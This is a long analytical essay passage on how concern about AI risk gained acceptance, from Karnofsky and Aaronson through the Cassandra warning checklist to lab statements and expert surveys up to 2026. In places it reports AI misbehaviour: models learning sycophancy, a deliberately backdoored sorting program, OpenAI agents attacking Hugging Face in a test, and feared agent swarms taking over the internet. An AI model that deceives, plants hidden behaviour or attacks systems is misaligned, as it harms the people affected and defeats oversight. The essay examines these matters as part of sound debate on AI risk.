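
Deferring to the experts was reasonable in 2007 but less so by 2012, because by then he could have asked some of them for their reply, and the AAAI panel's interim report had contained little in the way of one.

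### Tools that people turned into agents

AI companies now sell agents, in which a language model typically proposes an action, such as a computer command, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result. The model then proposes the next step. Karnofsky was right that programmers can separate calculating from acting. Many coding agents can pause for the user to approve each command, and the same model can work as a chatbot that only answers questions.

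But the separation protects people less than he expected, because the second step is easy to put back and approving every command is tedious. Karnofsky had considered the objection that people would build agents in a race for power. He answered that anyone so reckless would also ignore a theory of Friendliness, so it would be better to stop them with security measures. But people built agents largely because customers wanted work done, and the companies that build them employ safety researchers who can use research on making agents safe.

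He had also assumed that a tool has no reason to deceive, because it is instructed to calculate a result and then display it clearly. Nobody writes that second instruction into a neural network. Training shapes the calculation and the report together, and a model rewarded for answers people approve of may learn to tell them what they like to hear, even if it takes no action in the world.

The agents on sale don't match the institute's picture very well either. The institute expected a machine that maximised a single fixed utility function, whereas these systems take on whatever task the user types. They can still do harm, as OpenAI's agents showed when they attacked Hugging Face. Karnofsky's objection was a good one in 2012, because it identified an assumption that the institute had never properly defended, but it failed as a forecast of what people would build.

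### Aaronson from a distance

Aaronson is a theorist of quantum computing who started out in AI. At Cornell he learned from Bart Selman, later co-chair of the AAAI panel, and programmed robots to play football. In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson (2008) was reviewing a book by Kurzweil, so he wrote mostly about utopia and very little about losing control. He gave several reasons for not spending his life on the subject. He thought researchers would first have to answer much easier questions, which they couldn't yet do. He also argued that the further away a goal is, the more likely people are to find on the way that it was the wrong one. A few people were already thinking about the subject, as others thought about asteroids, and he saw nothing wrong with that. If forced to guess, he would have said that human-level AI was "many more centuries or millennia" away, though he allowed for surprises.

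Yudkowsky answered in the comments that Aaronson was confusing his ignorance of how to build AI with knowledge that it was far off. He wrote that powered flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years away or impossible when they were five years away. He was right about this, although his own dates for AI had no better basis.

Aaronson wrote in a later blog post that his views had evolved. Deep learning and reinforcement learning were known methods, but it had been far from obvious that they would work so well when people just ran them on faster computers with more data. By then a program had learned to beat every human at Go without studying human games. Many, though not all, of the AI researchers he trusted most had started to worry. He still considered authoritarianism, climate change and nuclear war more urgent than AI risk.

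Aaronson joined OpenAI in June 2022, planning to stay for a year, and stayed for two. Readers of his blog had asked what would persuade him to work on AI safety, and he had replied that he would need a technical question he might be able to answer. Jan Leike of OpenAI saw the exchange and wrote to him. In *OpenAI!*, Aaronson gave two reasons for his new optimism about the research: his former student Paul Christiano and others had begun to develop a mathematical theory, and researchers could now test their ideas on systems such as GPT-3.

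Aaronson explained his reasoning in a podcast interview (Filan, 2023). He said that a science needs either a clear mathematical theory or data, because researchers need something outside themselves to show them when they are wrong. Quantum computing had long had theory without interesting experiments, and deep learning had data without much theory, but for decades AI safety had neither. Like Ng with his comparison to Mars, Aaronson had doubted that anyone could do useful work on the problem yet, though he had never denied that machines could surpass people.

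Aaronson was also hopeful because he expected AI systems to learn deception gradually. Someone had asked GPT to write a sorting program that secretly treated the number five differently, and it produced code with a condition named "not five" that applied when the number was five. He compared GPT's skill at deceit to a preschooler's. He agreed with Yudkowsky that the problem sounded impossible if AI systems went straight from this to plotting in secret. His optimism therefore depended on clumsy attempts coming first and on people catching them.

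### Accepting the concern without the doctrine

Aaronson, in *Reform AI Alignment* (2022), joked that if concern about AI was a religion, it was now big enough to have a Reform branch as well as Yudkowsky's Orthodox one. He listed eight differences between the two branches. Reformers worry at least as much about people misusing AI as about AI with aims of its own. They expect a slow disaster that well-informed people can see coming, whereas the Orthodox fear a machine that turns from harmless to murderous within days. Reformers want to study existing systems and win over mainstream science and the public. They doubt that even a very intelligent AI could take over the world without a power supply, machinery and probably human allies.

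Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who leaned towards the older view, replied that four of the eight were mischaracterisations. He said that Yudkowsky had often allowed for a transition of months, for example, and that nobody denied that a machine needs electricity. He thought the real disagreement was over how easily the machine could persuade or trick people into helping. So part of the difference between the two branches comes from how Aaronson described the older one.

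Aaronson accepts the modest claim and rejects the strong one. Aaronson, in *On being wrong about AI* (2023), explained where he had got his 2% chance that an AI would destroy humanity in the way Bostrom's paperclip-maker might. He had taken the geometric mean of about 50%, which his friends in Yudkowsky's circle might consider sane, and about 0.1%, which his other friends might:

√(0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 0.022

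He was joking about this method's rigour, but it is close to what Lewis recommends. The problem is that the answer depends on who one's friends are. He put a much higher probability on a catastrophe in which AI plays some part.

### Evidence, argument and company

Karnofsky changed his mind because of how experts received *Superintelligence*, although he thought the book restated a case he already knew. Aaronson responded mainly to new evidence from working systems, rather than to a better argument. That evidence bears on how soon powerful AI might arrive and whether anyone can study it. As with Selman's colleagues, it is much weaker evidence that such AI would escape control.

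Aaronson's old position was partly reasonable. He points out that Yudkowsky didn't expect progress to come from simply enlarging neural networks either, and that most AI experts were just as surprised. Mikhail Belkin, who works on the theory of machine learning, commented that in 2010 the theory had suggested such progress should be impossible with any method in the foreseeable future. But Aaronson thinks he made a mistake that better reasoning would have caught. He asked for proof from people who predicted dramatic change but not from people who predicted that things would stay much the same. Anyone who has no idea when something will happen can't plan as though it were centuries away.

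Aaronson also admitted in *OpenAI!* that he had kept away from the subject until he could justify it to critics by pointing to impressive systems. He defended this by saying that he could think of almost no research programme that had succeeded over decades against the opposition of mainstream science, and that with a looser standard he might have taken many dubious worries seriously. He compared himself to the many scientists of the 1930s who waited before taking nuclear chain reactions seriously. That policy works for most scientists only because a few people like Szilard don't follow it. Aaronson granted that his defence might be self-serving.

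Karnofsky and Aaronson made the same mistake. In 2014 Aaronson wondered why nobody was training a chatbot on all the text on the internet, and supposed that the experts had a good reason he didn't know about. Karnofsky had supposed the same about the experts' silence on AI risk. Both deferred to reasons that nobody had given. Such reasons often do exist, and people don't write essays about the times when they asked and got a good answer, but asking takes little effort.

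Money doesn't explain either change. Aaronson published his change of view before OpenAI hired him. Karnofsky's wife is president of Anthropic, a conflict of interest that, according to 80,000 Hours, he mentions himself, but he changed his mind years before the company existed. Their interests are a stronger reason to discount their current opinions than their original changes of mind.

### What two converts can't show

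Karnofsky and Aaronson were picked because they changed their minds, so they can't show how often doubters do. It would be easy to find two such people whether 5 doubters in 100 had come round or 95. The systems that changed Aaronson's mind did not persuade the physicist Mark Srednicki, who commented in 2023 that he had seen nothing to suggest superhuman AI was close. He was a careful doubter too, because he named a test that would impress him: a machine finding the elementary proof of a famous theorem about prime numbers, given the basic facts the proof needs. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are much more eminent converts, but they would also be examples picked because they changed their minds.

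Karnofsky and Aaronson were also not typical doubters. Both were early readers of the blog where Yudkowsky and Hanson debated, and Karnofsky liked its style of reasoning so much that he distrusted his own interest in it. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, commented on a draft of Karnofsky's 2012 critique and later advised him on science. Amodei and Christiano also helped to start the safety group at OpenAI, the company Aaronson joined. Because of these connections, their agreement counts for less by Goldman's standard than the agreement of two strangers would.

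A fair comparison would include careful people who once feared AI and then stopped. They are probably harder to notice, because someone who loses interest in a danger has less reason to write about it at length and no new job to announce. Yudkowsky and Aaronson moved in opposite directions on whether safety research could help. In 2008 Yudkowsky was urging capable people to work on AI safety, while Aaronson saw nothing useful for them to do. By 2022 Aaronson thought the field was becoming productive, and Yudkowsky thought humanity was almost certainly doomed, though Filan pointed out that he still wanted people to try. After watching the same systems appear, both were more convinced that AI mattered, but they disagreed more about what research could achieve.

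## A 2017 checklist for true warnings, applied to Yudkowsky

Karnofsky and Aaronson each took years to decide what they thought of the warning about AI. Officials who receive warnings need a faster way to judge them, and in 2017 two former officials, Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, offered them a checklist in *Warnings*. Clarke had been the White House's chief adviser on counter-terrorism and had warned about al-Qaeda before September 2001. Eddy had been a director at the National Security Council. Their checklist was meant to distinguish people who correctly warn of disaster from those who are wrong, and Yudkowsky was one of their living test cases.

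### How they built it

Clarke and Eddy had noticed that investigations after a disaster often turned up an expert whose prediction the authorities had ignored. They call such people Cassandras, after the Trojan princess in Greek myth who could see the future but could not persuade anyone. They studied seven cases: Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident, mining disasters in West Virginia, the rise of the Islamic State group (ISIS), Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, and the financial crisis of 2008. They turned the recurring features into a score, the Cassandra Coefficient. It has four headings, under which The Washington Times (2017) counted 24 items. The user scores each item as high, medium, low or absent.

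| Heading | Items | Main items |
|---|---|---|
| The warning | 6 | Nothing like it has happened before; experts mistakenly agree that the risk is low; it sounds like science fiction; some response is available |
| The decision-makers | 7 | Nobody is clearly responsible; leaders have other plans, do not understand the technical case, dislike the remedy, fear looking foolish, or settle for token measures |
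| The person warning | 7 | Is a proven expert; relies on data; thinks unconventionally; feels personally responsible; is anxious; puts people off |
| The critics | 4 | Demand more certainty than anyone can have; have money or reputation at stake; are not experts; say that now is not the time |

In a Big Think video, Clarke called the person giving the warning the most important of the four. His Cassandras are internationally recognised experts who often run the programme that collects the data and have typically never predicted a disaster before. One of them, the financial analyst Harry Markopolos, went to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) six times with formulas and charts to show that Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money. Clarke says the officials Markopolos spoke to were lawyers who did not understand the mathematics.

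### What they said about Yudkowsky

In an article for the technology news site GeekWire, Clarke and Eddy called Yudkowsky "a divisive figure" and asked whether he was a modern-day Cassandra. They reported his view that people must build something like ethics into a superintelligent machine from the start, because it will be too late once the machine can reprogram itself. He told them the machine might be five, forty or sixty years away and that nobody knew which. They thought "wait and see" was an inadequate response, and pointed out that no international body could keep track of every project. They also reported that he was fairly sure he would fail, and that he made the strong claim that humanity was probably doomed.

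They compared his warning with those about the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after people responsible for its O-ring seals had warned that the seals could fail. Those people knew the seals, whereas nobody had ever built the machine that worried Yudkowsky. In the book, Clarke and Eddy declined to endorse any of their present-day candidates and left the decision to the reader.

Peter McCluskey, an investor, found two mistakes in the book's chapter on AI. In Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018), he quoted the chapter's claim that nearly every expert expected an intelligence explosion within 70 years. He replied that fewer than half did, and that Clarke and Eddy might have confused an explosion with human-level AI. The mistake matters for the checklist because Yudkowsky would hardly have been a lone voice if nearly every expert had expected an explosion. Clarke and Eddy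 also wrote that Yudkowsky envisaged "checks and balances" to keep AI under control. McCluskey thought that in Yudkowsky's own scenario this would work about as well as mice trying to control humans by setting up checks and balances among them. He still considered Clarke and Eddy's account better than most laymen's.

### Scoring him as of 2017

Yudkowsky looks weakest on technical expertise. According to MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, Clarke insisted that a Cassandra must be a recognised expert in the field of the warning, not "any old person off the street". Yudkowsky fails this test if the field is computer science, since he had no degree and very few peer-reviewed papers. He passes if the field is the control of machines more intelligent than people, because he helped to found it, but by that standard anyone can become a leading expert by founding a field. He also fails Clarke's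 condition about earlier predictions, because he once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity.

Yudkowsky's reliance on data is hard to score because so little data existed. Clarke says his Cassandras gave other experts their data and challenged them to find the mistake. Yudkowsky could offer only arguments, and he replied at length when Hanson disputed them. The checklist allows for missing data because of what Clarke and Eddy call scientific reticence, meaning that scientists may hold back until the evidence is conclusive, by which time it is too late to act. The climate scientist James Hansen, who expects the sea to rise much faster than official forecasts predict, told Clarke and Eddy that he would have to melt Greenland repeatedly to satisfy his critics.

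Yudkowsky made the same point about AI, but he had no earlier superintelligence to study. Hansen, as Clarke explains in The Penn Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, could point to a period more than 100,000 years ago that was only about 1°C warmer than today and had seas 5 to 9 metres higher. Anyone who warns of something unprecedented can say that proof will come too late, so this excuse doesn't distinguish true warnings from false ones.

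An off-putting personality counts in the warner's favour, because Clarke found that people who are right become more strident when others ignore or ridicule them. At the MIT event Joel Brenner, a former head of American counterintelligence, agreed, but added that many such people have "a special talent for burning bridges". Yudkowsky would score high on this test. Clarke and Eddy found him divisive, and Karnofsky had complained that people at Yudkowsky's institute put disagreement down to inferior rationality. But rejection makes cranks strident too, and it can't fully explain Yudkowsky's stridency, because he was already making very confident forecasts in 1999, before he began to warn about AI.

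He would also score high on outlandishness. Clarke argues that people dismiss true warnings because they sound like films. His example is an asteroid destroying a city, which makes people laugh and think of Bruce Willis. But asteroids have hit the Earth many times, so anyone who takes the risk seriously can look at the evidence. Someone who looks past AI risk's resemblance to science fiction finds Omohundro's and Yudkowsky's arguments, and still has to judge them. Many ideas also sound outlandish because they are false.

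Some critics did have professional interests at stake. Ng was working for the Chinese internet company Baidu when he made his remark about Mars, and AI researchers in general had reason to fear for their funding. But Karnofsky and Aaronson had no such stake and were also unconvinced. To score this item, we would have to know what the researchers would have thought if their careers had not depended on AI, and nobody can say. The list also has no item for what the warner gains, although Yudkowsky's institute depended on donations from people who believed him. Anxiety is another item on the list, and as McCluskey observed, it is impossible to score in a stranger.

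A sympathetic reader could therefore score Yudkowsky high under every heading, and a strict one could score him low under the heading that Clarke considers most important. Disagreement that wide is plausible. Clarke and Eddy's warner about cyber attacks on industrial equipment was the engineer Joe Weiss. In the trade publication Control Global, Weiss scored his own warning on 17 of the items and compared his ratings with those of Dale Peterson, another specialist. Weiss's score was higher than Peterson's on 13 items and lower on none. Weiss answered "high" and Peterson "low" on whether experts mistakenly agreed that the risk was small. Both men knew the subject well and took the danger seriously.

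### McCluskey's test on Madoff

McCluskey tested the checklist on a warning that proved right, about Madoff's fraud. Of the 24 items, ten supported the warning, eight clearly did not, and six were unclear but probably did not. Under the checklist's four headings, the person giving the warning scored high, the decision-makers moderate, and the warning itself and the critics low. He concluded that the checklist would have led him to give the warnings about Madoff "somewhat low priority".

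This result is worse than it sounds, because Madoff was one of the seven cases Clarke and Eddy used to draw up the list, and a checklist should do better on those cases than on new ones. McCluskey also knew how the story ended, which should have tempted him to score generously. But he was only one rater, and he suspected that Clarke and Eddy would disagree with some of his scores. Markopolos would score higher if they gave extra weight to the person behind the warning, as Clarke's remarks suggest they should.

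McCluskey began to apply the list to four other warnings, including those about al-Qaeda in the late 1990s and about dihydrogen monoxide, a joke name for water. He gave up when he saw that his answer to each would be a firm "maybe". He thought a checklist that made people less certain was useful, but doubted that Clarke and Eddy had intended this.

### The cases nobody scored

The list's design is a more serious problem than the vagueness of its items. Clarke told Big Think that he and Eddy had looked for people who had accurately predicted a disaster and been ignored. That search can show which features true warnings share, but not how often false warnings have the same features. A feature is evidence that a warning is true only if it is more common among true warnings than false ones.

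Suppose that experts or officials brush aside 1,000 warnings, of which 20 later come true. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | High score | Low score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Came true | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Did not come true | 294 | 686 | 980 |
| Total | 312 | 688 | 1,000 |

The checklist gives a high score to 90% of the true warnings, but also to 30% of the false ones. Because false warnings are far more common, only 18 of the 312 high-scoring warnings, or about 5.8%, come true. The top row alone therefore makes the checklist look better than it is. A high score is still useful, since it nearly triples the 2% chance that a warning had before scoring.

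The checklist's usefulness depends on how many false warnings score high, which is shown in the bottom row. If 882 of them had scored high, a warning with a high score would have a 2% chance of being true, the same as before, and the checklist would be useless. If only 49 had, the chance would be about 27%. The top row is the same in all three versions, so Clarke and Eddy could not work out which version was right by adding more cases like Katrina and Fukushima, however many they found.

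The book says that people ignore most predictions of doom because they should, and McCluskey notes that it gives a little attention to failures such as Ehrlich's forecast of famine. But Ehrlich might have scored well on the checklist, because he was a professor who used population figures, felt a duty to speak out and expected governments to do too little. McCluskey sees false warnings in finance every day. One of the book's seven past cases is an analyst who foresaw Citigroup's near-collapse in 2008, and McCluskey says that thousands of equally competent people are always warning that something is wrong with some company. He ignores most of them because he can't tell their good warnings from their bad ones. Ralph Gonzalez made a similar objection in a comment on Clarke's essay in The Penn Gazette. He said he could predict a severe downturn for every major city in the world and be right about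 a few of them, but people should still ignore him.

Clarke and Eddy also left out true warnings that people heeded. McCluskey points out that someone persuaded the operators of one Japanese nuclear site to prepare for a very large tsunami, and the site was adequately protected. The only difference he could find in the book between this person and those Japan ignored was that this person seemed more confident, or perhaps louder.

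A fair test would have mixed true and false warnings from the past, removed the outcomes, and asked people unfamiliar with the cases to score them. Without such a test, Clarke had no basis for writing in the same essay that the experts whose warnings we now ignore are "very likely to be right".

### Points for being rejected

Sixteen of the 24 items describe reasons people might not believe a warning or act on it. They include all the items about decision-makers and critics, and all those about the warning except the availability of a response. Clarke and Eddy chose seven past warnings that had met with resistance, so we would expect them to find busy officials, unclear responsibilities and dismissive critics in each case.

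Giving a warning points for such things comes close to the Galileo gambit. Clarke and Eddy do not fully commit it, since they also demand expertise and data, and someone who had only opponents would score badly under the heading that matters most to Clarke. But if two warners had equal expertise and data, the one rejected by more people for bad reasons would score higher. The item about experts who mistakenly agree that a risk is low is circular, because nobody can score it without first deciding whether the experts are wrong, which the checklist was supposed to help with.

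Some of these items rest on a legitimate idea. Rejection by experts usually counts against a claim, but it counts for less if the critics never looked at the argument or if someone was paying them. A tobacco company's scientists would presumably have rejected any warning about smoking, sound or not. Discovering their motives is a reason to ignore their rejection and look at the other evidence, but it isn't evidence that the warning is true.

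The resistance items make more sense as a guide to what to investigate. Clarke and Eddy say their score indicates that a warning is both probably accurate and in danger of being ignored, but these are separate questions. Officials with other plans will neglect true and false warnings alike, but an extra hour of study is more useful on a warning that nobody else is examining. Clarke wants the White House to have a National Warning Office to do this work. McCluskey thought it cheap enough to be worth trying, though he doubted it would make much difference. Such an office would do better to keep separate scores for accuracy and neglect. Yudkowsky's warning would have scored lower for neglect in 2017 than ten years earlier, because Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk had expressed similar fears. Its score for accuracy would have depended mainly on his arguments, and the checklist has no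 item for whether an argument is sound.

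## From internet forums to laboratories and governments, 2014 to 2026

Stuart Russell, who joined those warning about AI in 2013, had far better standing than anyone at Yudkowsky's institute. He was a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and had co-written the standard textbook on AI. He raised the problem on a panel at an AI conference that year, and in spring 2014 he published an article about it with Stephen Hawking and other physicists. They argued that what matters most in the short term is who controls AI, and in the long term whether anyone can. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out a few months later, and many AI researchers dismissed it as philosophy.

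Some deep-learning researchers came close to calling Russell an outsider to AI, although he was the field's best-known textbook author. They saw him as a representative of "good old-fashioned AI", the older, logic-based methods that neural networks were replacing. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three pioneers of deep learning, all played down the danger at the time. A layperson using the test of standing would have had to choose between Russell and the pioneers of the newer methods.

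In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers and people worried about AI together in Puerto Rico. An open letter followed, calling for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial". Hinton, Bengio and LeCun signed it, as did Horvitz, Selman and Dietterich from the 2009 panel. The letter made the subject respectable, but it is poor evidence of what its signatories believed about catastrophe. It did not mention extinction, anyone who wanted AI to work properly could sign it, and LeCun remained a sceptic.

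### Fear as a reason to build AI

Some people who feared AI decided to build it. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. He put the chance of human extinction soon after the arrival of human-level AI at maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and said nobody had a good estimate. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. In February 2015, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. That December, he and Elon Musk helped to found OpenAI, partly because they didn't want Google to control such a technology alone.

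Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls wondering years earlier whether to work on AI at all. He decided that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, so a careful company could reduce it by setting an example. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

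Legg, Altman and Amodei all worried about AI before their companies had much to sell, so today's profits can't explain why they started worrying. But unlike Hinton and Bengio, they already had the concern when they entered the industry, so their seniority now doesn't show that neutral experts found the argument convincing. Their concern also gave them a reason to do work that they found exciting and that later made them rich.

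### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Hinton left Google in May 2023, aged 75, and explained his thinking to several interviewers. He had expected machines to take another 30 to 50 years or longer to become more intelligent than people. While trying to design computers that learned more like brains and used less energy, he came to suspect that the brain was the worse design. A brain has about 100 trillion connections. The largest language models then had perhaps a trillion but held far more facts than any one person knows, which suggested to him that their training method stored knowledge more efficiently than the brain does.

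His other technical reason was that identical copies of a model can share what they learn. Thousands of copies can each study different data and then combine the changes to their connections, so every copy learns from all of it. People have to teach one another slowly, in words. He also pointed out that there are few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one.

These are real arguments from someone who knows the subject, but the two technical ones support only the claim that machines could become much more intelligent than people, perhaps quickly. They don't show what goals such machines would have. The point about control is a loose analogy, because no species has ever had the chance to design and train a more intelligent one.

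In the mid-2010s Bengio thought it reasonable for a few people to study AI risk, but considered other problems more pressing. He changed his mind in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him explaining that researchers had expected AI in "decades or centuries", but that it might now be a few years away. He worries most about agency, meaning systems' ability to act as well as answer. Bengio has said he knew Russell's arguments earlier but didn't take them seriously enough, partly because he wanted to feel good about his own work.

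That admission weakens the case for having deferred to experts like him before 2023. If one of the field's most respected members was avoiding an uncomfortable conclusion, others may have been too. But his admission is only weak evidence that the conclusion is true.

Like Aaronson and Selman's colleagues, both men had learned mainly that powerful AI was closer than they had thought. They had been colleagues for decades and changed their minds within months of each other after seeing the same systems, so their shifts aren't fully independent evidence. International Business Times reports that in September 2026 Hinton called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but also said that nobody knows how to estimate it.

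### One sentence, a summit and a report

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought it asked for far too little. Two months later the Center for AI Safety said in its one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, signed it. The centre kept the text short to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks.

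The sentence states the modest claim almost perfectly. It gives no probability or date, so someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could honestly sign it.

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*. They acknowledged that the most capable AI systems might cause catastrophic harm, deliberately or not. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes to test such systems.

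The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. Its first full edition, written by 96 experts and published in January 2025, is close to the kind of literature review that Anderson tells laypeople to look for. It recorded wide disagreement about loss of control, which some experts thought implausible, some thought likely, and others thought fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

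Official enthusiasm for AI safety then cooled. During 2025 the British institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its name, and the American one also dropped the word "safety". By then the United States had elected a new president, and governments everywhere had become more interested in the economic benefits of AI. No experiment since Bletchley had shown that AI was easy to control. Neither governments' acceptance of the warnings about AI at Bletchley nor their later retreat showed whether the warnings were correct.

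### The companies ask to slow down

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and later said companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

On 28 July, AI company employees published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. By signing, they were not asking anyone to slow down yet. According to the AI education firm SmarterX, the signatories included Amodei, Legg and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces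 a supporting statement in which OpenAI said the world might one day need to slow down.

By September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly in the very near term.

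In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors and the Hugging Face attack had shown what misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He wanted outside evaluators inside AI companies, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally agreements with authoritarian governments.

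Amodei still thought that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. He argued that models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. This resembles Aaronson's old reason for staying away from the subject. But a pause could also have given governments time to write rules, and they didn't need a dangerous model to do that.

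The heads of the other leading companies responded quickly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour period, but their positions differed. Altman promised to admit independent evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

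President Trump rejected the proposal. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes Trump's reply that "whoever wins AI wins" and reports that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, and Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. The Associated Press described the accord as a promise to "self-police".

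The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, says this could revive stalled legislation. On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI both went further. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, proposed a law with mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, and regulators who could block models without adequate safeguards. It would also impose a waiting period before a new model could help develop its successor. He still rejected a pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

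A few hours later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people. They suggested measuring this partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it.

Some people thought this was too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei doesn't really argue for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

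### What researchers say in surveys

Executives and people who resign in protest are a poor sample of expert opinion. AI Impacts, a research project, has made the best-known attempt at a better sample, with four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences.

| Year of survey | Responses | Response rate | Outcome in question | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | "Extremely bad" long-run effect of human-level AI, such as extinction | Median 5% |
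| 2022 | 738 | 17% | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Same | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 2024 (published September 2026) | 2,052, of which 1,580 analysed | 10% | Same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |

Since 2022, the main survey question has been how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that 1,321 people answered this version in 2023. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports the results of the fourth survey. When the researchers combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents had put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% at 25% or more.

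People answered the latest survey in December 2024, so the rise from 5% to 10% was not a reaction to the events of 2026.

The low response rate is a serious weakness, because people who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it. If only a quarter of those who ignored the latest invitation would have put the risk at 10% or more, the true share would be about 28%, not 51%. The bias could also run the other way, since Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the companies were.

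Small changes in wording also affect the answers more than they should. In 2023, one group of researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI would cause extinction or disempowerment for any reason. Another group gave a median of 10% for the chance that it would happen because people could not control AI, even though this narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one. Forecasts of timing have the same problem. In the latest survey, respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2098.

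The respondents also disagreed widely with one another. The median was 5% or 10%, but according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), their answers in 2023 ranged from 0% to 100%.

These surveys are still good evidence that concern is widespread. The median would not have been 5% three times in a row if most respondents had thought the danger was science fiction. In 2023, 70% of respondents also wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research, up from 49% in 2016.

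The surveys don't show agreement on the strong claim. Only 26% of the latest respondents put the chance of catastrophe at 25% or more, so at most about a quarter could have thought it more likely than not. The comparison is slightly unfair to the strong claim, which is about what will happen if AI development doesn't change course. A researcher who thinks catastrophe is 60% likely on the present course, but also sees a 75% chance that governments will change course and remove the danger, would answer 15%. Nobody knows how many respondents reasoned this way. People at a Harvard event who answered a version of the question about "unimpeded" AI gave a mean of 50.5%, but they had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject.

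Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, and only 9.7% expected it to be extremely bad. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same poll, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI.

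A larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. Financial losses of $100 billion were enough to count as a catastrophe, so the result is less alarming than it can sound.

So there is something like a consensus that the danger deserves research, though much weaker than the agreement on climate change that Anderson could point to. There is no consensus on how large the danger is.

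### How much the acceptance proves

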